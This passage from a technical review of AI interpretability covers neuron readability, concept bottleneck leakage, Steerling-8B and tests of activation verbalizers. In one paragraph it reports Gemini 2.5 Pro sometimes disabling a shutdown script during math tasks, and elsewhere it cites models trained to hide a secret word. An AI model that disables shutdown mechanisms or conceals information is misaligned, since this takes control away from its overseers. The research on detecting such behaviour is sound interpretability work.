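| Qwen3-32B poles with one main job (2026) | roughly 90% |
| Poles that are not arbitrary mixtures, in smaller samples of strong activations (2026) | about 97% |

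The first two rows come from the same project and differ by a factor of five only because their thresholds differ. The 2023 project also scored how well a label predicted a neuron's activity, whereas Cammarata's 90 percent depends on what an auditor counts as one job. So some of the increase may come from the change in method rather than from newer models or better tools.

Cammarata acknowledges that the figure depends on such choices, including how far to count weak activations. For example, a neuron for Donald Trump responds weakly to MAGA hats and to people around him, and a neuron for the Titanic responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Some of the Titanic neuron's activity seemed unrelated because the tool looked only at the preceding words and missed that the next word was "boat". He included a single number partly because early reviewers wanted one, and he advises against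 relying on its exact value.

### Why neurons looked tangled

The best-known examples of tangled neurons come from InceptionV1, an early image-recognition network. Researchers could make sense of almost none of the neurons in its last layer. Cammarata blames design flaws that overloaded the network's later layers, as well as weak tools. When he retrained the network with ordinary design improvements, keeping its size and training data the same, he could easily interpret 99 to 100 percent of the neurons in the last layer.

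He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. The neurons in the small versions covered broader concepts. A small network had one neuron for many kinds of car, while larger ones had separate neurons for particular kinds. According to the superposition hypothesis, the small versions should have packed unrelated concepts together to save room.

The most famous tangled neuron responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of an *MIT Technology Review* article, Cammarata now thinks it detects a V shape they share. He also reexamined a circuit that he and Chris Olah found in 2019, in which a car feature seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons. They had assumed that later neurons recovered the car from this combination, but he now reports that no later neuron reads it.

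In language models, he attributes most of the remaining confusion to what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron comes to respond to something related to what it already detects. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Anyone who saw only the first and last stages would think the neuron had two unrelated functions. Its history explains the connection, but someone inspecting only the finished model may not be able to see it.

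In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (November 2026), Tigges, Kowal and colleagues followed the essay with tests on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model that sends each token to a few specialized groups of neurons called experts. Removing the weakest 92.2 percent of expert neuron activations at each step raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9 percent.

AI agents then wrote a description of each neuron they studied, and other models predicted the neuron's behavior from the description alone. These models could tell a passage that activated the neuron from random text 95 percent of the time. The researchers also switched off neurons and replaced their strong activations with values predicted from the description, which repaired 73 percent of the damage that such a replacement could repair. A model could also use the descriptions to write passages that activated neurons more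 strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. These results are better evidence than the 90 percent figure, because a vague or false description would have failed the tests. Tigges and colleagues still found some neurons with several unrelated roles.

### Replies to the neuron claims

The essay drew enthusiastic reactions and some sharp criticism. *Media Monitor* lists three responses. Chris Potts of Stanford considered it little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01 percent of how a top model works. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but did not think it changed the overall picture much. Cammarata agreed that some readers had taken his claims too far, and said it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

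inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated the removal test on 23 open models. It measured how many neurons each model has to keep per token if its prediction error may rise by no more than 2.9 percent. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9 percent in the smallest model to 21.5 percent in the largest. But the larger model has far more neurons, so the number kept rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. At ten seconds per description, reading about all of those for a single token would take almost 800 hours. An inspector with a narrow question would need only some of them, but readable neurons clearly don't make a large model quick to read.

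Goodfire's test also left one always-active expert untouched. When inneratom-ai included that expert, it found that the model kept about 18 percent of its active neurons, compared with 7.8 percent in the experts Goodfire measured. inneratom-ai did not test the 90 percent claim in its reply but plans a separate study of it.

In another reply, *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (2026), the forum user testingthewaters questions the choice of texts behind the results. The user points out that safety researchers want to predict what a model will do in unfamiliar situations, and asks for tests on gibberish, malicious prompts and patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt itself. The user also suggests comparing any explanation with what an inspector could predict from the prompt alone.

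Neurons can also be readable when other parts of the network are not. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, agrees with Cammarata about neurons but expects something like superposition in the main channel between layers. She argues that packing features together saves more room there, and that doing it everywhere would create too much interference. If she is right, an inspector can read what individual neurons add to the channel but still has trouble reading the total.

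In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) studied what neurons add rather than what activates them. They found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1 percent of the cases they sampled. Changing a model's output about a fact usually required changing many neurons, but most of these represented something related to the fact.

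*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* reports mixed results for using neurons in practical safety work. Neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search but usually less well than classifiers trained on labeled examples. Adding a neuron's output direction to the activations changed a model's behavior about as well as trained methods did. An inspector could therefore start without collecting labeled examples, though detection would usually be less accurate than with a trained classifier.

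### Google DeepMind's change of direction

In 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave up its goal of fully reverse-engineering neural networks and turned to practical safety problems. Robert Wiblin, introducing an interview with Neel Nanda, reported that Nanda saw no path to deeply and reliably understanding what AI systems think.

DeepMind was disappointed with sparse autoencoders, and this was one of its main reasons. The team had spent much of 2024 on them, hoping to find a readable form for any activation. It measured progress by reconstruction error, but later concluded that nobody knew how low the error had to be or what lowering it would let an inspector do.

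The team learned more by testing the tools on specific tasks. It had predicted that a classifier built from a few readable features would work better on unfamiliar data than an ordinary probe, but this was mostly wrong. Sparse autoencoders also did poorly at removing knowledge from models. In the work on Claude Sonnet 4.5, sparse autoencoders did no better than the simpler method of subtracting one direction. Nanda uses that case in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025) to argue for tying research to tasks with measurable results.

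The team still considers sparse autoencoders powerful for finding things nobody thought to look for, such as a model's hidden goal or features that indicate whether the model has any information about a person. When researchers can already state their question, the team recommends collecting examples and using a simpler method.

Reading text was sometimes the simplest method. DeepMind's researchers wanted to know why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a shutdown script while solving math problems. Its written reasoning suggested confusion between two conflicting instructions, one to finish the problems and one to allow the shutdown. When the researchers stated in the prompt that the shutdown took priority, the model always complied. They didn't need its activations, which counts against the view that inspectors should generally start with activations. However, the evidence came from changing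 the prompt as well as from reading the reasoning.

DeepMind says it can't rule out that full reverse engineering would succeed with more time, and it doesn't want everyone to stop trying. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* argues that DeepMind's approach makes success less likely. If researchers judge every tool against simple methods that ignore a model's internals, they will keep whatever improves a score, whether or not it helps anyone understand the model.

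### Names and interventions

All four tools work on numbers, but people usually report the results in words. A researcher names a probe after the examples used to train it, and people or language models name features and neurons after the texts that activate them. The Jacobian lens comes closest to avoiding this because it calculates the words in its output, but someone still has to decide what a list of words means. McDermott's complaint about wishful names applies here too.

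The names can become as elaborate as those in a hand-built concept graph. Winnicki, Gnanasekaran and Darve (2026), in *Domain-Filtered Knowledge Graphs from Sparse Autoencoder Features*, turned features from an open language model into graphs of the concepts in a biology textbook. They first filtered out features for things like punctuation, partly by comparing the book with textbooks on history and geology. In one graph, they linked features that tend to be active in the same passages:

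link strength = passages with both / passages with either

If one feature is active in 40 sentences, another in 30, and both in 20, the strength of their link is 20/50, or 0.4. A second graph uses a transcoder to show which features at one layer seem to support which features at the next. An automated process then writes a label for each link.

The first graph grouped features from the same chapters, which is some evidence that it captured real topics, though weakened by the filter having already favored features concentrated in particular chapters. A link in this graph shows only that two features occur together, and the model may never use one to compute the other. The graph looks much like the walking assistant's, but its text is only descriptive.

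Intervening on a feature can test whether its name is right, because the result does not depend on the name. If the researchers in the Dallas case had called their two features G1071 and G1072, the swap would still have changed "Austin" to "Sacramento". Someone who knew only the codes could have worked out from the answers that one feature had to do with Texas and the other with California.

Interventions can also reveal effects that a neuron's label omits. Shone and Dunlap describe a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that adds the word "John" in two unrelated settings, one about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the other about who wrote the last of the four Gospels. Its automated label describes the texts that activate it and does not mention John. An inspector who relied on the label would see two unrelated subjects and might conclude that the neuron mixes separate concepts,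 though its effect on the output is the same in both cases.

One successful intervention doesn't establish that a feature's name is accurate. "Texas" could be too broad a name for a feature that the model uses only to look up capitals. To find out, researchers could repeat the swap with a question about the largest city in the state that contains Dallas. If the feature represents the state, the answer should change from Houston to Los Angeles. They could also swap in random directions of the same size, which should not produce such orderly changes. More generally, Méloux and colleagues recommend that interpretability researchers test an explanation against stated alternatives and report how uncertain they are.

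## Whether named concepts keep their meaning after training

People and programs name probes, neurons and features by studying an existing network. Developers can also choose a list of concepts first, reserve a place in the network for each one, and train the network until the number in each place matches the concept. Wentworth argued that a label can't establish what a node stands for, and researchers can use these models to test whether training can establish it.

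### From photograph to concepts to answer

In a concept bottleneck model, a concept detector turns an input, such as a photograph, into a score for each named concept. An answer network then computes the answer from those scores alone. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) trained such models to identify 200 species of bird from 11,788 photographs, using 112 yes-or-no concepts such as wing color and beak shape. They also trained models to grade arthritis in 36,369 knee x-rays, using ten concepts that radiologists rely on, such as bone spurs.

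Suppose a model has to tell a scarlet tanager from a northern cardinal. Both are red, but the tanager has black wings and the cardinal has a crest. The answer network might compute:

tanager = red body + 2 × black wings

cardinal = red body + 2 × crest

In a shaded photograph, the detector gives 0.9 for red body, 0.3 for black wings and 0.4 for crest. These scores give the tanager a total of 1.5 and the cardinal 1.7, so the model predicts "cardinal". A birdwatcher who doesn't recognize the species can still see that the wings are black and change 0.3 to 1. The tanager's total rises to 2.9, and the model predicts "tanager".

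Koh and colleagues simulated such corrections by replacing predicted concepts with the true ones. Correcting two concepts per x-ray lowered the typical error from more than 0.4 to about 0.3 on a grading scale from 0 to 3. Corrections also substantially improved bird identification, although the simulation assumed that experts always judge features such as wings correctly.

They compared three ways of training. In independent training, the detector learns from concept labels, and the answer network learns from the true labels without ever receiving the detector's scores. In sequential training, the detector learns first and the answer network then learns from its scores. In joint training, both learn together by reducing a single total:

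total error = answer error + λ × concept error

The weight λ sets how much errors in the named concepts count during training. Suppose one version of a network has an answer error of 0.20 and a concept error of 0.50, and another has 0.25 and 0.10. With λ at 1, the totals are 0.70 and 0.35, so training favors the version with more accurate concepts. With λ at 0.01, the totals are 0.205 and 0.251, so training favors the version with more accurate answers.

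| Training on birds | Wrong species | Wrong concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 24.0% | 3.4% |
| Sequential | 24.3% | 3.4% |
| Joint | 19.9% | 3.1% |
| Ordinary network | 17.5% | 9.3% (read with a probe) |

Joint training recovered more than half of the accuracy lost to the bottleneck, apparently without making the concepts less accurate. On x-rays, all three versions did at least as well as an ordinary network. When the researchers pasted the birds onto backgrounds that no longer matched their species, the joint bottleneck model got 48 percent wrong, compared with 63 percent for the ordinary network.

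However, when Koh and colleagues lowered λ to 0.01 on the x-rays, giving the model the correct concept values made its answers slightly worse. If the unit named "bone spurs" had held only information about bone spurs, the correct value should have helped.

### Two yeses and 2,500 messages

Leakage is information that passes through a named concept but isn't part of what its name means. Suppose a detector scores "red body" and "black wings" to two decimal places, and any score of 0.50 or more counts as "yes". For a bird with both features, scores of 0.50 and 0.50 mean "yes, yes", and so do 0.99 and 0.73. Each concept has 50 possible scores from 0.50 to 0.99, so the pair can carry 2,500 different messages that look the same to someone who reads only the names. Training the detector and the answer network together could turn 200 of these messages into a code for the 200 species. The answer network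 would then look up the species from the code, and both concepts would still count as correct.

The concept error penalizes such codes only weakly when λ is small. A common penalty for a concept that is present is −ln(score), which is 0.69 for a score of 0.50 and 0.01 for 0.99. With λ at 0.01, choosing 0.50 over 0.99 adds less than 0.007 to the total error, which a small improvement in the answers would offset.

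*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes the problem using two terms from information theory. A score is sufficient if it contains all the information about its concept, and minimal if it contains nothing else. Training a detector to predict a concept pushes the score toward being sufficient, but not toward being minimal. Koh and colleagues used concept accuracy to estimate how well the scores matched their names, but concept accuracy also doesn't measure whether a score is minimal.

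Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, looked for leakage by giving x-ray models only one concept at a time. A single concept should make a poor basis for a grade. The table shows the typical error in the grade for two of the ten concepts and for all ten together:

| What the answer was based on | Concept 1 only | Concept 10 only | All ten |
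|---|---|---|---|
| True concept values | 0.62 | 0.80 | 0.16 |
| Independent model | 0.58 | 0.79 | 0.44 |
| Sequential model | 0.56 | 0.75 | 0.42 |
| Joint model | 0.49 | 0.44 | 0.42 |

With only concept 10, the joint model did almost as well as with all ten concepts, and far better than the true value of that concept allows. The model's score for that concept must have carried other information about the knee. The independent model's performance stayed close to what the true value allows.

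Joint training rewards a detector for leaking, but leakage also happens when the detector is trained separately. In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) trained a detector for two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5", on handwritten digits that included no 4s or 5s, so the right answer to both was always no. They then froze the detector and trained a second network to predict from the detector's two scores whether a digit was odd or even. Half of the digits were odd, so true concept labels would have allowed only 50 percent accuracy, but the network reached 69 percent.

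The detector had never learned anything about odd and even numbers. But its scores depend on how far an image lies from the boundary between "4" and "not 4", and a 9 may lie closer to that boundary than a 0. The scores therefore carry information about a digit's general shape, which the second network learned to use. Mahinpei and colleagues got similar results with randomly chosen, meaningless concepts. They warn that a concept score can be useful even if the concept itself doesn't matter. For example, a score for "increased tremors" might predict Parkinson's disease very well in a dataset where tremors themselves barely predict it.

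Leakage gets worse when a concept is missing. In an artificial task, the answer was yes if at least two of three unrelated numbers were positive, but the researchers gave the model named places for only two of the numbers. The true values of those two concepts allow a score of 0.875, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The jointly trained model scored 0.999 because its two named places also carried information about the third number. Adding an unnamed place for the missing concept did not help. It did not reliably pick up the third number, and it sometimes held information about the other two.

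### Putting a number on leakage

Leakage usually doesn't lower a model's accuracy, so developers can easily miss it. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives the example of a model that tells men from women in photographs and stores the name of a basketball team under the concept "young". The paper proposes a score that compares how well the learned concepts and the true ones predict the answer, starting with the concepts least related to the answer. A score of 0 means the learned concepts never reveal more about the answer than the true ones, and a score near 1 means heavy leakage.

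Other measures use mutual information, which is how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) says that a concept leaks information about the task when

I(Ĉ; Y) > I(C; Y)

where C is the true concept, Ĉ is the model's version of it, and Y is the answer. In the digit experiment, the true concepts were always "no", so they contained 0 bits of information about whether a digit was odd. Finding out whether a digit is odd takes 1 bit, and a network that gets it right 69 percent of the time must have at least 0.1 bits to work with. All of this was leakage.

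A concept can also leak information about another concept. In *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025) measured the two kinds of leakage separately and found both in concept embedding models, a popular variant that represents each concept by a list of numbers instead of a single score. The list was meant to recover accuracy, but it also leaves more room for information not covered by the concept's name.

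Estimating mutual information normally involves training another program, and a weak one may miss information that the answer network can use. Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025) found in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* that the choice of program affected how stable their measure was. They tested it mainly on artificial data, where they knew how much leakage to expect. On real data, a low score is therefore weaker evidence that leakage is absent than a high score is that it is present.

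### What the remedies cost

Independent training is the simplest remedy, because an answer network trained only on true labels can't learn a code. On the bird task, independent training gave an error of 24 percent, compared with 19.9 percent for the joint model. Leakage may account for some of that difference by lowering the joint model's error.

Another remedy is to pass on only "yes" or "no" for each concept. Two concepts can then carry four messages, instead of the 10,000 possible with two-decimal scores from 0.00 to 0.99. But rounding hides uncertainty from the answer network, which would receive "yes" for black wings even if the detector gave a nearly undecided 0.55. Rounding also doesn't rule out leakage when there are many concepts, since 112 yes-or-no answers have about 5 × 10³³ possible combinations. Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no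 concepts captured more about the digits than one might expect.

Developers can instead accept that their list is incomplete and add an unnamed channel for everything else. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes a version that uses a second training goal to remove information about the named concepts from the unnamed channel. This may help the names keep their meaning, but part of each answer comes from a channel an inspector can't read. Koh and colleagues had pointed out that if the unnamed channel also contains information about wing color, correcting "black wings" no longer corrects all the model's information on that subject.

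Researchers disagree about whether all leakage is bad. *Foundations of Interpretable Models* (2025) gives the example of changing the brightness of some pixels in a picture of an apple, so that "red" stays the same but the model no longer answers "apple". The paper accepts this kind of leakage if developers control it well, because it can keep a model accurate when the named concepts are not enough. But if the same change affects the concept "edible", one concept is carrying information about another, which the paper describes as always undesirable. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* also points out that confining a model to its named concepts can make it much less accurate. Accuracy is a good reason to use a leaky model, but it doesn't make the model's concept names more reliable as explanations.

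*Caption Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes a model that writes a caption for a photograph and a text classifier that chooses the answer from the caption alone. For photographs from the 20 classes that the model most often got wrong, the researchers added one concept typical of the right class to each caption. Accuracy rose from 60.6 to 72.8 percent on a set of flower photographs, and the gains on other datasets were similar. So the classifier responds to the words. But the added concept was a strong hint, and the test can't show whether the original caption also carried a code in its choice of words, as the output of a natural language autoencoder might.

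### Language models with named concepts

Early concept models sorted pictures into fixed categories. A language model has to choose among about 100,000 tokens and write about any subject, so it needs far more concepts. *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2024) presents concept models that classify and generate text. The classifiers performed as well as ordinary models, and sometimes better. *Concept Layers* (2025) instead adds layers of named concepts to an existing language model.

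The largest attempt so far is Steerling-8B, a language model from the company Guide Labs with 8 billion parameters (the numbers that training sets). *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, August 2026) describes how the team first used other models to label about 11 billion short passages of training text with more than 33,000 concepts, from broad topics to tones of voice. In a blind test, people rated how well each concept's name fit words typical of the passages that carried its label. The automatic names scored 3.98 out of 5, and names written by people scored 3.50. This is evidence that the names describe the labeled text, but the test did not include the trained model's activations.

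Near the end of its computation, Steerling-8B splits the activation h into three parts:

h = named concepts + unnamed concepts + residual

Each concept has a fixed direction, and the model adds these directions together, weighting each by how active its concept is. The model develops roughly 100,000 unnamed concepts on its own. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* explains that the company works out what these represent afterward, from the words they promote most strongly. The residual is whatever the concepts don't account for.

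The last step from h to the scores for possible next words only multiplies and adds, so we can calculate each part's contribution. Suppose the word "goal" gets 4.0 points from a concept named "football", 1.5 from unnamed concepts and 0.6 from the residual, for a total of 6.1. Removing the football contribution should lower the total to 2.1. Any activation can be split exactly in this way, even with meaningless concepts, because the residual is defined as whatever the concepts leave out. The split is informative only if training keeps the residual small and the names accurate.

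### Agreement, validity and the missing condition

Madsen and colleagues call an explanation faithful if it meets two conditions. The first, agreement, is that its scores predict the effect of an intervention within a stated tolerance. In the football example, the score for "goal" should fall by 4.0 points. The second, validity, is that the model was trained on the kind of altered state the intervention produces. Otherwise the test may show only how the model behaves on unfamiliar input.

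An inspector might blank out a word in the prompt to measure how much it matters. Most language models have never processed text with blanks, but Steerling-8B was trained to fill them in.

In an early test, researchers tried to steer the model's writing by adding a concept's direction to its activations, which they had not done during training. Roughly a third of the less common concepts never became active, no matter how strong the intervention was. The researchers then trained the model on such interventions. For 72 randomly chosen concepts, the average score for expressing the concept rose from 1.07 to 1.25 out of 2, and the score for writing quality rose from 0.97 to 1.06. Before this training, asking for the concept in the prompt had scored 0.91 for expressing the concept and 1.59 for quality, so controlling concepts directly still produced considerably worse writing.

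An explanation can pass both tests even if its concepts are misnamed, since renaming "football" would not change the 4.0-point drop. Madsen and colleagues therefore add a separate condition, interpretation, which requires a concept's description to say accurately what its variable encodes. Their example is a concept named "sports" that also carries hidden information about gender. Its effect on the output may be exactly as predicted even though its name is incomplete. They classify such leakage as a failure of interpretation, so even perfect agreement can't rule it out.

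### Performance against ordinary models

To measure how concepts affect performance, Madsen and colleagues trained language models with and without them, using amounts of computing power ranging over a factor of about 1,000. They tested models that write one token at a time and models that fill in blanks, like Steerling-8B. According to their fitted curves, ten times more computing power lowers the prediction error of models that write one token at a time by about 13 percent without concepts and 15 percent with them. For models that fill in blanks, it lowers the error by about 11 percent without concepts and 15 percent with them.

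The performance penalty from the concepts therefore did not grow with scale in these experiments. But the faster improvement is probably an artifact, because all the models with concepts used the same large list of them. That list accounts for about 89 percent of the parameters at the 10-million scale and only 4 percent in Steerling-8B, so the smallest models with concepts started at a disadvantage. An earlier report, Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo's *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* (2025), found nearly overlapping learning curves for the two kinds of model and called interpretability a "fixed tax".

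It is harder to tell how much the concepts lower Steerling-8B's performance, because no ordinary model was trained on the same text for comparison. Steerling-8B averaged 51.6 percent on seven standard tests. Six older open models of similar size, trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing power, averaged between 48.2 and 67.3 percent. After Guide Labs trained it to follow instructions, Steerling-8B averaged 33.6 percent on a different set of six tests, compared with a mean of about 45 percent for five other models. Madsen and colleagues call this competitive for the computing power used, but the gap is large. They attribute some of the model's weaknesses to training text with little math and code and to a period in which they blanked out too many words, neither of which has to do with concepts.

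### How much passes through unnamed parts

An accurate name is of limited use if most of the computation goes around it. Madsen and colleagues measure the share that passes through concepts by adding up the sizes of the contributions, ignoring whether they are positive or negative:

share = (named + unnamed) / (named + unnamed + residual)

Steerling-8B scored 0.876 before instruction training, so about 12 percent went through the residual. Guide Labs' announcement, *Steerling-8B*, gives a similar figure of over 84 percent for the concepts. Both figures count named and unnamed concepts together, so neither measures how much of an answer an inspector could explain using the 33,000 names chosen in advance. For example, if the residual contributes 1 point, the concepts' share is 8/9, or 0.89, whether the named concepts contribute 7 points and the unnamed ones 1, or the reverse.

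The design described in 2025 had no residual. Removing the residual from Steerling-8B would have automatically raised the score to 1, but the researchers kept it because the model performed considerably worse without it. A score of 1 would not have made the unnamed concepts any more readable.

The named and unnamed parts also became harder to separate as training went on. Madsen and colleagues track this with an overlap score, which is lower when the two parts carry more independent information. They also had a language model rate from 1 to 5 how well the words that each named concept promotes match its name:

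| After | Overlap of named and unnamed parts | Match between names and promoted words | Share through all concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main training | 1.91 | 3.73 | 85.1% |
| A shorter second stage | 1.55 | 3.77 | 87.6% |
| Instruction training | 2.86 | 3.81 | 89.3% |

The overlap nearly doubled after instruction training, although the training was supposed to preserve the separation. Someone who looked only at the last two columns would miss this and conclude that the training had improved the names. The researchers suggest that concepts may behave differently in conversations than in ordinary text, but they have not established the cause. The overlap score also detects only linear relationships, so two parts could share information nonlinearly and still have a low score.

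The model's error in detecting concepts stayed at 0.002 throughout. A low error is easy to reach here because the figure is an average over more than 33,000 concepts, nearly all of them absent from any given passage. If ten were present, a program that always gave every concept the same probability, 10/33,000, would have an error of about 0.003.

### Training conditions and a test for names

A concept's name is most likely to stay accurate if its score is trained only on labels for that concept, and the network that uses the score is trained on the true concept labels. Independent training does both, and Margeloiu and colleagues concluded that it may be the only training method that works as intended. Steerling-8B used a temporary form of it. Early in training, the researchers replaced the predicted named concepts with the true ones, partly to prevent leakage. They later did this half the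 time and then not at all, because true labels aren't available when the model is in use. By the end, the model was learning to predict words from its own concept scores, so training could again reward leakage.

The labels also have to be right for each example. In the bird dataset, Koh and colleagues gave every bird of a species the same concept labels, so if most crows had black wings, all crows were labeled as having them. A detector trained on such labels can do well by recognizing the species and predicting its usual wing color. Margeloiu and colleagues found signs of this when they traced which pixels affected each concept prediction. The prediction for "wing pattern" depended on the whole bird, even with independent training, and the prediction for "leg color" did not depend on the legs. They cautioned that the tracing methods may not suit this kind of model.

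Changing the input would be a more direct test. *Measuring What Matters* (2026), which introduces artificial test data for concept models, describes a user who digitally enhances the dots in an image so that a dot detector picks them up. An inspector could repaint a bird's wings in an image and check that the model's value for "black wings" changes, then repaint only the legs and check that it stays the same.

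An inspector could test whether the score contains other information by swapping scores between examples that have the same true label. If two photographs both show black wings and the detector scores one 0.62 and the other 0.94, swapping the scores should make little difference to the answers. Some difference is legitimate if one photograph is blurred, so the inspector should use clear examples and repeat the swap many times. If accuracy still drops, the scores contained information about something besides black wings.

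The same test would work on the "sports" concept in a language model. The inspector would collect passages that are equally clearly about sports, half about women's teams and half about men's, and swap the concept's activity between the two groups, leaving everything else unchanged. If the model's preference for "she" or "he" shifts consistently, the concept also carries information about gender. Since the overlap in Steerling-8B rose during instruction training, the inspector would have to test the finished model and test it again after any further training.

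## Whether text descriptions of activations are true and complete

Developers of a concept bottleneck model choose its concepts in advance, so they can compare each concept's score with a label. A verbalizer produces free text about an activation whose full content nobody knows. Researchers have therefore tested such text mostly on things they can check, such as what the prompt contained or which facts a model had learned.

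### Descriptions of the prompt and descriptions of the model

Suppose someone asks the walking assistant about Mill Lane, and a verbalizer describes one of the resulting activations as "a street that gets slippery in the rain". The assistant's language model may have represented the slippery surface at that point. Or the verbalizer may have inferred from the activation that the question mentioned Mill Lane, and added the slipperiness from its own training. The description is the same in both cases, but in the second an inspector learns nothing about the assistant that wasn't already clear from the question.

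*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) defines privileged information as information that someone can get by inspecting a model's internal states but not by prompting the model. The researchers tested two ways of turning activations into text. The method of Pan and colleagues trains a verbalizer to answer questions about activations, while Patchscopes inserts an activation into a copy of the model that has had no extra training. The questions covered six kinds of fact: a country's currency, the country a dish comes from, an athlete's sport, an athlete's position, the company behind a product, and the constellation a star belongs to. As a control, the researchers gave the same model the original text and the question, but no activation.

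| Average share of correct answers | Llama 3.1 8B | Ministral 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Trained verbalizer with activations | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Patchscopes with activations | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| Text only | 0.64 | 0.68 |

The trained verbalizer did better than the control on some tasks, such as naming an athlete's sport with Llama (0.84 against 0.76), and worse on others. Overall, the activations gave no advantage, so a good score on these tasks isn't evidence that a verbalizer conveys anything beyond the prompt. The researchers also trained a separate model to rebuild the prompt from Llama's activations, and had an ordinary copy of Llama answer from the rebuilt text. That copy got 82 percent of the currencies right, compared with 79 percent for the trained verbalizer. A verbalizer could therefore succeed by recovering the prompt and answering with facts learned in its own training.

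To separate the two models' knowledge, Li and colleagues invented people with attributes such as favorite foods, sports and board games, and trained only the target model on their biographies. When both the names and the attributes were made up, neither method answered any question correctly. In another version, they shuffled realistic attributes among the people so that names no longer hinted at the right answers. The verbalizer's answers then matched what the names suggested more often than what the target had learned.

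In the reverse experiment, the verbalizer was trained on the invented facts and the target was not. If the verbalizer had reported only information from the target, it should have scored zero, but it scored between 12 and 45 percent, depending on the attribute. Some answers were probably correct by chance, since each attribute had at most ten possible values, but the verbalizer could not have got even the list of values from the target.

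The failure on invented people may also be explained by the activation not containing the answer. A model that reads a name may not retrieve the person's favorite food until someone asks about it. In a related experiment, a linear probe found the right attribute only 18 to 38 percent of the time, so the activations may have contained little of this information. The reversed experiment doesn't have this problem, and it is the clearest evidence that a verbalizer can present its own knowledge as the target's.

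This result also matters for the audit of Claude Haiku 3.5, where the natural language autoencoder (NLA) began as a copy of the altered model. Its verbalizer could have gotten the invented Oxford paper from its own weights, so the explanations are weak evidence that the activations contained anything about the paper.

Other tests suggest that descriptions can contain information that is not in the prompt. *Activation Oracles* (2025) evaluated its question-answering verbalizers on tasks whose answers are absent from the input text. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues used models that other researchers had trained to conceal a secret word. They subtracted the original model's activations from the altered model's and had an NLA describe the difference. The descriptions revealed the word for most models. Further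 training on such differences also helped with models left out of that training, whose secrets the verbalizer could not have learned from it.

Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, looked for information in a model's activations that the model can't state. They asked Qwen3-8B to guess the age group of a blogger, the native language of a student writing in English, or the period in which a passage of prose was written. Qwen received either the text or NLA explanations of four to eight activations taken from random places in the text. The researchers worded each question in 32 ways, and for almost every wording Qwen guessed more accurately from the explanations than from the text. Its activations must have contained clues that it did not use when it answered directly from the text.

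Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model, did far better than Qwen from the text alone. This fits a limit described by Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*. For any fact that the transcript settles,

information in explanation ≤ information in activation ≤ information in transcript

because the activation is computed from the transcript and the explanation from the activation. A weak reader may still get more from the explanation, as Qwen did, but an ideal reader would not. Explanations are therefore most valuable for facts that the transcript leaves open, such as why the model chose its answer, and these are also the hardest to check.

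### False claims about the input

Anyone can check an explanation's claims about the prompt by reading the prompt. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 extract these claims from the explanations for Claude Opus 4.6 and judge whether they were true. Claims about a text's theme were more reliable than claims about details. According to figures quoted by Zhang and Turner (2026) in *How robust are natural language autoencoders?*, 64 percent of claims about themes were judged true, compared with 28 percent of claims about named people or things and 24 percent of claims about details. Most false claims were still related to the text. For instance, an explanation for a passage about Korean historical records included a specific source that the passage did not mention.

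The share of false claims stayed roughly the same throughout training. But *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) reran the method on three open models and found that the share rose as reconstruction improved. The paper also examined four NLAs that Anthropic had released for open models, and found that the prompt contradicted or failed to support between 76 and 93 percent of the claims in their explanations. Yet a language model that read only an explanation could pick the true continuation of the text from ten candidates at least 96 percent of the time.

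One example shows how an explanation can be both useful and inaccurate. The source passage says that Jonn Hart is a stage name and that his real name is Di'Jonn Grizzell. The explanation correctly states that the passage gives someone's real name, but the names it gives are Kristopher Ellis, Scott Gellell and Tracy Ellzell. A reader could use it to recognize the passage but not to learn the man's name. The percentages also need careful reading, because a claim counted as "unsupported" may still be true. For example, an explanation may correctly mention a word that the model expects to come next, even though nothing in the prompt supports that claim.

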